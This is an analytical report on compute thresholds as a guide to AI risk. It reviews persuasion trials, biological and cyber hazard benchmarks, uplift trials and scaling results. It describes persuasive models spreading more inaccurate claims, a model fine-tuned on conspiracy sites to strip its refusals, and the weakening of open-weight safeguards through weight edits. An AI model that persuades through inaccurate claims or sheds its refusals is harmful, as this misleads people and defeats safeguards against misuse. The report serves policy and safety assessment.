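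To separate the effect of compute from the effect of each developer's post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight base models from the Qwen 1.5 and Llama 3 families on the same 100,000 general conversations, which weren't selected for persuasion. The models' pre-training compute ranged from 7.2 × 10^21 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of about 5,000. The paper calls this "effective compute", but the figures are simply 6 × parameters × training tokens, with no adjustment for efficiency.

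The researchers then fitted a straight line relating persuasive effect to the logarithm of compute. A more flexible curve didn't predict the effect significantly better.

| Models | Points added by ten times the compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Post-trained by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The trials assigned participants to models at random, so they give a causal estimate of the effect of talking with any one model. But they did not assign compute at random, and the 1.83 slope is estimated from only about a dozen models, however many people talked with them. Identical post-training removes a major difference between the models' training recipes, but the Llama and Qwen models still differ in their pre-training data.

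The result for developer-trained models is harder to interpret because its interval includes both zero and, just barely, 1.83. A direct test in the version published in *Science* estimated that the slope for these models was 1.39 points lower, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72 (Hackenburg and colleagues). Compute probably predicts persuasiveness less well among developer-trained models, but the evidence for a difference is weak.

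### Post-training in units of compute

Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The August 2024 version shifted opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok 3 (9.1), although those models used an estimated 6 and 12 times as much compute. When the two GPT-4o versions were compared directly, the gap was 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2-point difference between their separate effects.

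At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 3.5 points corresponds to a 160-fold increase (10^(3.5/1.59)). Starting from the estimate for GPT-4o, this would bring training compute to 6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 12 times that of the largest known training run. The conversion is very sensitive to the slope, and the ends of the slope's 95% interval give increases of 44-fold and 1,900-fold. The table applies the central slope to other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

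| Change | Gain (points) | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160-fold |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 71-fold |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (Llama 3.1) | 2.32 | 29-fold |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28-fold |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (developer-trained models) | 0.63 | 2.5-fold |
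| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 | 1.9-fold |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August version of GPT-4o. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about a fiftieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4o, far below the European threshold.

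Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems in this way. But their own system wasn't that small, because it needed a model based on GPT-4o to judge every reply and tens of thousands of recorded conversations to train that judge. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which would have produced a self-contained small model, added only 0.26 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

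The reward model also helped developer-trained models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. These gains, like the benchmark gains from post-training, depend on what a model has already learned to do.

### Weak points in the comparison

Hackenburg and colleagues used the same outside estimate of compute for both GPT-4o versions, which assumes that the two are equal in scale. If OpenAI did more pre-training between the two releases, post-training would account for less of the 3.5-point difference. Errors in the compute estimates for closed models may also have flattened the slope for developer-trained models.

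That slope is based on only seven models, and one of them can change it a lot. The third trial compared both GPT-4o versions with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and the compute estimates for all four lie within a factor of 12. An unweighted line through the four published effects falls by 0.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, but it rises by 0.7 if the March version of GPT-4o is left out. That version was unusually persuasive and contributes to both the low slope and the large benefit of post-training, so the two findings are partly the same.

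The participants were paid volunteers from an online platform, all in the UK, and may not represent people elsewhere or people who would avoid such a conversation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites an estimate that chatbots are about as persuasive per person as video advertisements made by people, but that getting voters to talk with a chatbot is expensive, and more training compute doesn't reduce that expense.

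Most of the measurements also came immediately after the conversation. One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't estimate how persistence varies with compute, so the slopes describe only immediate changes of opinion.

### Earlier evidence of diminishing returns

An earlier experiment used the same approach with short written messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, fine-tuned 22 open-weight base models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters on the same 10,000 examples. They added GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and had each of the 24 models write 30 messages of about 200 words. Then 25,982 adults in the US gave their opinions, most after reading one message.

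The persuasive effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count, or 2.9 points for ten times the parameters. The paper describes this as "sharply diminishing returns", while the 2025 paper describes a reliable return to scale. Both patterns are logarithmic, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of points and each extra unit of compute adds less. The effect sizes are also compatible if developers increase training tokens in proportion to parameters. Ten times the parameters then takes a hundred times the compute, so 2.9 points becomes about 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute.

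Returns to model size might shrink even faster among the largest models. The fitted line predicts a gain of 4.7 points from 7 billion parameters to 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for the two closed models. But neither closed model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. This comparison could easily miss a real difference, because the design assigned only about 350 participants to each of the smallest models.

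Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they completed the task more reliably. The researchers scored each message out of three for being readable, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a significant effect. The closed models already had full marks, which led the researchers to expect a ceiling on how persuasive short messages can be. They hadn't planned to adjust for the score, and another quality that improves with size could produce the same result.

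Persuading someone in conversation takes more than readable text on the right topic, so larger models have more room to improve. In the 2025 trials, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a short message.

### How many claims a model makes

The number of factual claims in a conversation helps explain why post-training and prompts matter so much. In the 2025 trials, this number accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across experimental conditions, and for 75% among developer-trained models. When prompted to give facts and evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

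When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the August version. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they add more claims. Inaccuracy itself didn't seem to make models more persuasive. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information increased its share of inaccurate claims but not its persuasiveness.

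*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested the importance of volume more directly by slowing models down. The study compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

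Compared with a non-political chat, elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points and randomly recruited laypeople by 4.7. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who returned after coaching with the AI that had beaten them still trailed by 4.1 points. The two GPT-4o versions differed by about as much as laypeople and elite debaters did.

In one condition, the researchers limited the models' replies to human speed and length. The average reply fell from 294 words, delivered almost at once, to 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which left the models level with the coached debaters. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that loss corresponds to a more than 400-fold cut in compute, even though the models'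 training compute hadn't changed.

Both length and speed changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants also enjoyed the slower conversations less, though their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell about twice as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is suggestive evidence that claims cause the difference, because there were so few groups and the number of claims was not randomly assigned.

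The study provides little evidence on whether scale has made newer models more persuasive. Its models had an average effect of 13.9 points in the first two experiments, higher than the 10.6 points for frontier models in 2025. But every model in those experiments used the fact-heavy prompt, and the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to do well. The study also gives no compute figures.

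The advantage also held when participants made a small real decision about how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked with professional fundraisers. The researchers found no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Changes in political attitudes faded too. Among participants who answered again after 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. If effects fade at the same rate whatever a model's size, the 1.59 points from a tenfold increase in compute would shrink to about a quarter of a point.

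### Training stages on a single base

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues kept the pre-trained model fixed and varied only the later training. They began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered to refuse fewer requests. They first trained it on conspiracy websites to overcome its remaining refusals, then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation to train it to favour the more persuasive of two arguments. The 835 US adults in the trial read either neutral texts or personalised ones written by GPT-4 or by the model after one of these stages.

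Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added almost nothing, perhaps because it reused the same arguments.

This study provides weaker evidence than the 2025 trials. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister it, and they didn't test Llama before the conspiracy training, so some of the gain might come from repairing damage done by that training. Their results for GPT-4 are also hard to interpret. On average, GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral text did, but in a supplementary regression it changed them more than neutral text did, whether starting attitudes were low, medium or high.

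The two studies also differ on which kind of training works. Fine-tuning on persuasive examples helped in the 2026 trial. In the 2025 trials it did not help significantly, but choosing among candidate replies did help. Fine-tuning may have had more to correct in the 2026 model, which had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites, than in the 2025 models, which had already learned to hold general conversations.

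## Biology, chemistry and cyber tests of models below the legal thresholds

Developers usually test for biological, chemical and cyber hazards with question sets and agent tasks, which cost much less than trials with people. On several biology question sets, open-weight models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP now score well above human experts. A compute threshold at that level therefore misses some models with expert-level scores. It is harder to tell how much such a model would help someone cause harm.

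### Four models and their human baselines

Three of the biology tests come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory work, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting in virology, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with dangerous pathogens. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no incorrect ones. With four statements, random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries.

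The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has simpler questions with four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. The questions cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats but leave out the most sensitive material. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In each challenge, a model has to find a hidden piece of text.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results on all of these tests for Meta's coding model, CWM, and three other open-weight models. Only gpt-oss-120b has a compute estimate here. It took about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, which used roughly as much as GPT-3, so its total is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the other three, the table gives the 6ND total if each had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-8B was. CWM would have needed 52 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold.

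| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | VCT | HPCT | MBCT | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | About 3 × 10^24 | 40.7% | 48.1% | 47.4% | 86.3% | 73.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Unknown, perhaps up to 3.7 × 10^24 | 27.3% | 39.4% | 41.8% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Unknown, perhaps up to 7.6 × 10^24 | 25.7% | 33.2% | 38.5% | 83.2% | 65.9% | 25.0% |
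| CWM | Unknown, perhaps up to 6.9 × 10^24 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 32.7% | 78.1% | 64.6% | 25.0% |
| Human experts | – | 22% | 31% | 33% | – | – | – |

All four models are probably below the European threshold, yet gpt-oss-120b scored nearly twice as high as the experts on the VCT, while CWM only matched them. The margins of error on the three SecureBio tests are 6 to 9 points, so gpt-oss-120b clearly beat the experts, but the order of the other three models is uncertain.

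These models did worse on open-ended tests. BioLP-Bench asks a model to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail, without offering any options. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 25% and the other three scored between 12% and 18%. Human experts score 38.4%, according to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of similar skills, Shanghai AI Lab found that an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9%, close to the experts' 79%. Choosing from a list is evidently easier than spotting the problem unaided, as someone working in a laboratory must.

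OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss-120b found a similar pattern. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimated the most that a skilled misuser could get from the model. On an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the worst-case version fell short of the expert baseline of 54%, a demanding standard set at the 80th percentile of experts. On long-form questions about biological threats, it beat the experts' 20%. The released version scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer, so a developer who tested only that version would have badly underestimated the model's knowledge.

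Across SecureBio's tests, the worst-case version averaged about the same as OpenAI's closed model o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Training R1 took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two models with similar compute had similar scores. However, Wallace and colleagues didn't prepare R1 the same way, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what the rival models could do.

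### Newer models with similar compute

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 open-weight models on newer versions of these tests. Reflection AI's Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its reinforcement learning was unusually large, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, an average attempt of 30,000 tokens would add about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Beam is probably well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since attempts would have to average about 360,000 tokens for the total to exceed it.

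The table adds World-Class Biology (WCB), a set of free-response research questions. Dashes mark scores that the report shows only in charts.

| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | VCT | HPCT | MBCT | WCB | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 48.5% | 37.9% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 52.0% | – | – | 38.2% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | – | – | 47.7% | – | – |
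| Kimi K3 | Unknown | 50.5% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Unknown | – | 60.0% | 59.0% | 43.4% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | 56.4% | 60.7% | – | – | 77.5% |
| Human experts | – | 21.1% | 31% | 33% | 14% | – |

V4 Pro used nearly three times as much pre-training compute as Beam but scored the same on the VCT and almost the same on WCB. Based on the slope of 0.789 from the 809-model study, V4 Pro should have scored about 9 points higher than Beam on the VCT. Beam came out about seven months after V4 Pro's preview, and better training methods could account for much of the shortfall. Chance could also account for some of it, because the VCT has only 107 text questions and its scores have a standard error of about 5 points.

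Gains over time at a fixed amount of compute look larger. Beam and gpt-oss-120b used similar amounts of pre-training compute and were released more than a year apart. Beam scored 11 points higher on the VCT and 13 points higher on the HPCT. The two teams used different test versions and settings, but the expert baselines barely changed, which suggests the questions didn't become much easier.

The models' ranking varies from test to test. Beam came first of the 13 models on the HPCT but near the bottom on WMDP chemistry, where scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. It also came eleventh on each of two agent tasks that involve working on DNA sequences with software tools, though each task uses only ten sequences.

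### How closely hazard scores follow size and general ability

Within one model family, hazardous knowledge rises steadily with size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 3 models on the biology part of WMDP. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. The paper found similar patterns in the chemistry and cyber parts and in the Qwen 2.5 family.

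After correction for guessing, the Llama scores are 40% and 80%, a gain of 1.8 in log-odds. If all five models had the same number of training tokens, the gain would be about 0.69 for every tenfold increase in compute. The slope for MMLU-Pro in the 809-model study was 0.79, so hazardous knowledge of this kind seems to grow with compute about as fast as ordinary academic knowledge. The estimate is rough because the models come from three successive releases and Meta didn't train them in the same way.

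This fits the broader findings of *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), which combined models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of capability and compared it with their scores on tests that researchers use to track AI safety. Scores on about half of the safety tests closely followed general capability and training compute. Scores for weaponization risk, where higher means safer, had a significant negative correlation with capability, meaning that more capable models tend to know more that could be misused.

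Later results mostly agree for knowledge tests. In Meta's comparison, the four models rank in the same order on the VCT, the HPCT and the MBCT. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology-related text in gpt-oss-120b's pre-training data, which might have made the model weaker in biology than its general ability suggested. But its biology scores were similar to those of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general scores and no such reduction. General ability therefore predicted the biology scores well despite the difference in training data.

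WMDP is becoming less useful for comparing leading models because their scores are close together. Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both scored about 86% on the biology part, slightly above Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 13 times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-120b. Part of this apparent gain in efficiency comes from differences in how the models were tested. Dombrowski and colleagues recorded the option to which a model immediately gave the highest probability, whereas Meta let gpt-oss-120b reason before answering. Reflection AI's chemistry tests also used the immediate answer, so a low score there may reflect weak recall rather than weak reasoning.

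### Cyber tests and the lag behind closed models

Security knowledge and success in security challenges are less closely connected. On the cyber part of WMDP, Maverick scored highest of Meta's four models (70.5%) and gpt-oss-120b lowest (61.4%). Their positions were reversed on Cybench, where gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 challenges and Maverick solved 7, counting a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. The difference of four challenges could be due to chance, but the results don't support using a knowledge test in place of a practical one.

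Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b scored below o3 on every cyber test, except that both scored zero in simulated networks without hints. When gpt-oss-120b failed at security challenges, the cause was mostly general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, and less often gaps in security knowledge. An agent's success at hacking therefore depends heavily on the same skills as its success at other long tasks, and reinforcement learning can improve those skills a lot with little extra compute.

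Updated versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share the same pre-training, show how much later training can matter. Shanghai AI Lab reports that V3 solved 25% of Cybench challenges and R1 solved 7.5%. It probably swapped the figures, because it cites the gap as evidence that reasoning helps, and R1 is the reasoning model. Either way, one model solved more than three times as many challenges as the other.

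Open-weight models have improved considerably since then. Reflection AI tested its 13 models on 50 private challenges. The two best solved 31, and the weakest solved 6. Success fell steeply with difficulty. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. Every model solved between one and six of the 14 hard challenges, and only one solved the single expert-level challenge. Because the challenges are private, leaked answers can't explain the results, but Reflection AI notes that better software around the model could raise the scores materially.

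The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match, on cyber tests, closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by six to ten months.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls three- to tenfold a year, the closed models that V4 Pro matched would have needed between 1.4 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. This rough estimate assumes that cyber skills follow the general trend and that the closed models were typical of their time, neither of which is certain.

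An open model can be only a few months behind the best closed model and still be much less capable. Suppose three closed models, released four months apart, solve 20%, 30% and then 70% of a set of challenges. An open model that solves 30% is four months behind the leader but 40 percentage points below it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a gap in ability, reporting that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest closed models with strong cyber skills.

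AISI's estimate also covers only two models and one field, so it doesn't support conclusions about open-weight models in general or about biology, where the evidence is mostly from question sets. Even within cyber, results depend on the test. On CAISI's security challenges, V4 Pro was well behind Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only about two months before V4 Pro's preview.

### Models trained on biological sequences

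Training compute is an even weaker guide to the hazards of specialised biological models. Evo 2, for example, was trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. The 6ND rule counts a letter of DNA the same as a piece of a word, so a DNA model and a chatbot can have the same compute total and almost no skills in common. A DNA model cannot answer the written questions in the VCT or WMDP. Any hazard would come from its ability to predict or design biological sequences, and that ability depends on which organisms' sequences the developer included in the training data.

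President Biden's executive order on AI allowed for this difference by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold of 10^26. The European presumption applies to general-purpose models, so a specialised model might fall outside it no matter how much compute was used to train it.

Biological foundation models, and chatbots that operate specialised biological tools, also lack standard tests, so Shanghai AI Lab left both out of its assessment. Pairing a chatbot with a biological model is a particular problem for compute thresholds, because each could be far below any threshold and the two could still be more useful together than either is alone.

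### From test scores to practical help

The real concern is uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. A small trial by Reflection AI shows how far uplift and test scores can diverge. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten could use only an early version of Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3. The participants did no laboratory work. An expert then graded each plan against 14 criteria.

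Both models had scored about twice as high as experts on the HPCT, but nine of the ten participants with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi K3 group. Without one person who scored 56, the Kimi K3 group's average would have been about 1.

The trial can't establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It had no control group without AI, so it compares the two models but doesn't measure the uplift from either. It was also tiny. If one participant out of ten makes some progress, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. A single unusually successful participant may also be the person a safety test needs to find, even though an average treats that person as an outlier.

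Refusals make the low scores harder to interpret. In Reflection AI's separate safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 83% of harmful requests about biological weapons, and Kimi K3 did so for 63%. Some participants may have scored zero because the model refused to help, not because it was incapable of helping. Refusals are less reassuring in an open-weight model than in a closed model whose developer controls access, because users can modify the open model's weights to reduce refusals.

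Test scores can also overstate uplift. An exam question states the problem clearly and supplies the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Carrying out a written plan also takes manual skill, equipment and materials, which an exam doesn't test. Larger trials can measure more of this, but they are slow. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial that AISI commissioned, had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Leading developers released new models during those months, so even a well-run trial tends to describe models that newer ones have already surpassed.

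## Prediction at the frontier

Lawmakers use compute thresholds to identify the most capable models, but the link between compute and capability is hardest to check for these models. Compute could predict capability poorly among them for three reasons. A tenfold increase in compute may raise the scores of large models less than those of small ones. Leading models may use such similar amounts of compute that other differences between them matter more. The compute figures may also be too inaccurate to reveal the relationship. Only the first reason would mean that extra compute has become less useful.

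### The slope above and below the median

The most direct evidence for a weaker relationship comes from the 809-model study. Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median compute and ran their regression on each half. In the lower-compute half, a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds of an MMLU-Pro score, compared with 0.47 in the higher-compute half. A model that scores 50% after correction for guessing would rise to 75% at the first rate and 61% at the second.

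The gap of 0.63 between the two estimates is suggestive, but it could be due to chance, which the study doesn't test. The standard errors are 0.240 and 0.116, so if the estimates were independent, the gap would have a standard error of 0.27, and an ordinary test would give a p-value of about 0.02. But the study clusters its standard errors by developer, and only seven developers have models in the lower half. A test that allows for so few groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small in such cases. Most of the developers also appear in both halves, so the estimates aren't fully independent.

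Some of the flatter slope in the upper half could also come from errors in outsiders' estimates of compute for the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models, which are all in that half. The study includes a check without the 16 least certain figures, but that check pools all the remaining models, so it doesn't show whether the slope still falls with size.

The Llama 3.1 family avoids this problem because Meta published the compute figures. Corrected for guessing, its slope falls from 0.87 between the 8B and 70B models to 0.44 between the 70B and 405B models, similar to the split in the larger study. The smaller models had unusually long training, and adjusting for this with the method Whitfill and colleagues used for time horizons changes the slopes to 0.56 and 0.35. Some flattening remains, but three models are too few to establish a general pattern.

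### Evidence that the relationship has held

Mertens and colleagues also let the slope vary by release date. It was 0.64 for models released before October 2023, 0.77 for the next nine months and 0.80 from then until March 2025. Neither increase is statistically significant, but there is no sign that compute mattered less for newer models. The sample contains no reasoning models, so this result doesn't cover the largest recent change in training methods.

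The rise in compute's share of the top model's performance, from 77% to 88%, is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation uses the same slope for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, so the model with far more compute will usually get a larger share of its score from compute. It therefore can't show whether the slope is lower for top models. If the slope of 0.47 applied to the whole difference in compute between the two models, compute would contribute 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. That would still be about 70% of the improvement, though the true share also depends on the doubtful compute figure for GPT-4.5.

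Zhang and colleagues fitted the upper boundary of GPQA Diamond scores for closed models whose compute they treated as known. A simple S-curve in compute gave nearly the same boundary as a more flexible curve, which suggests that the S-curve is a reasonable shape for closed models too. This result doesn't show how much of the variation in scores compute explains, or rule out diminishing returns, because an S-curve can itself level off. If any of the compute figures were inferred from benchmark scores, part of the agreement would also result from that inference.

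### How a narrow range lowers R²

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a narrow range of compute lowers R² among leading models. If compute were the only measured influence on scores, R² would be:

R² = β²V / (β²V + S²)

Here β is the slope, V is the variance of log₁₀ compute and S is the standard deviation of the scatter around the line. In the 809-model study, the slope is 0.79 and log₁₀ compute has a standard deviation of about 0.95. The 41-fold gap in efficiency among major developers' models corresponds to a scatter of about 0.5 in log-odds.

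With these values, R² is about 0.7. For models spread evenly over a single tenfold range of compute, the standard deviation of log₁₀ compute is only 0.29, and R² falls to 0.17. The table shows the same calculation with the slopes from the two halves of the major developers' models.

| Points of log-odds per tenfold increase in compute | R² over the wide range | R² within one tenfold range |
|---|---|---|
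| 1.10 (models below the median) | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 0.79 (all models) | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.47 (models above the median) | 0.44 | 0.07 |

Narrowing the range of training compute lowers R² more than cutting the slope from 0.79 to 0.47 does. So even if the relationship between compute and capability were unchanged, the correlation among one year's leading models would be weak.

The calculation assumes that compute and scatter both follow bell curves in the full sample, that the scatter is equally large at every level of compute and unrelated to it, and that the compute figures are exact. It also combines the spread of compute across all the models with scatter measured only among major developers, and that scatter excludes average differences between developers and release periods. Including those differences would lower both values of R². In the actual data, only 32% of the variation across all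 models is attributed to compute. If compute estimates were typically wrong by a factor of four, the 0.17 would fall to about 0.03.

Small samples also make a correlation hard to detect. With a true R² of 0.17, a study of ten leading models would find a statistically significant correlation only about one time in five. Failing to find one is therefore almost no evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

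R² also understates how useful compute is for comparing particular models. With the same slope and scatter, a model trained with ten times the compute of another would score higher about 87% of the time. That falls to about 70% with three times the compute and 58% with one and a half times. These figures apply to models that differ only in compute and random scatter, so a difference in release date or type of post-training could easily reverse the order.

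### The largest training runs and the index leaders

GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 have the largest published compute estimates, but none of them ever led the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares each model's Epoch AI score with that of the leading model at its release. The compute figures are third-party estimates, and those for GPT-4.5 vary especially widely.

| Model and date on the index | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score | Leader at the time | Leader's score |
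|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 137.6 | o1 | 142.7 |
| Grok 3, April 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 139.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 146.9 | o3-pro | 147.5 |

Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so the scores shift slightly. The values in an earlier Epoch AI table differ somewhat, but all three models still trail the leader of the time.

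GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 were clearly behind the leaders, whose error intervals don't overlap with theirs. Grok 4 was only 0.6 points behind the leader, o3-pro, and both have error intervals at least three points wide, so they were effectively level. The leaders' compute is largely unknown, so the comparison shows only that the largest known training runs didn't produce the top scores.

The models ahead of GPT-4.5 were all reasoning models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, scored 139.7 with about a sixtieth of the training compute the table lists for GPT-4.5, though its lead is small enough to be uncertain. GPT-4.5 set a new record among non-reasoning models. The comparison is therefore evidence that training compute fails to predict how models with different kinds of post-training rank. It is weaker evidence that larger pre-training runs have stopped helping.

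tmychow argues that GPT-4.5 performed as well as its compute should have allowed, or better. The argument uses the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to estimate how scores rise with compute, then extrapolates from GPT-4 to a model with ten times as much. The index supports the basic result. GPT-4.5 scores about 11 points higher than the original GPT-4, and the average gain within model families was roughly 9 to 11 points for ten times the compute.

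This is less reassuring than it seems, because GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4. If training methods had also become three times as efficient each year, GPT-4.5 should have scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4. Either OpenAI's pre-training improved less than that, or added compute raised scores less than it had before. The index is too imprecise to show which, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 is more than nine points wide.

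A model with a good overall score can also be weak at a particular skill. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores about three points below GPT-4.5 on the general index. The order of the two leading models in September 2026 also depends on the skill measured. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A ranking of these two models by compute could match only one of those results.

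Small differences in release date matter too. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points in seven weeks. That gain is smaller than the error interval for most leading models, so which model leads at a given moment is a poor test of whether compute matters.

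### What reinforcement learning changes

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model that probably had a smaller training run. It scores 150 on the index, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. Every earlier GPT generation had used more compute than the one before, typically about 100 times as much. Epoch AI attributes the change to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on reinforcement learning for a smaller model, which offered higher returns.

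Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough costs. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same spending on post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI bases this tenfold saving on limited data and warns that it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI suspects that it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training tasks, and that competition made a long delay unattractive. If so, GPT-5's smaller training run reflects OpenAI's constraints in 2025 and isn't evidence that a larger base model wouldn't have been better.

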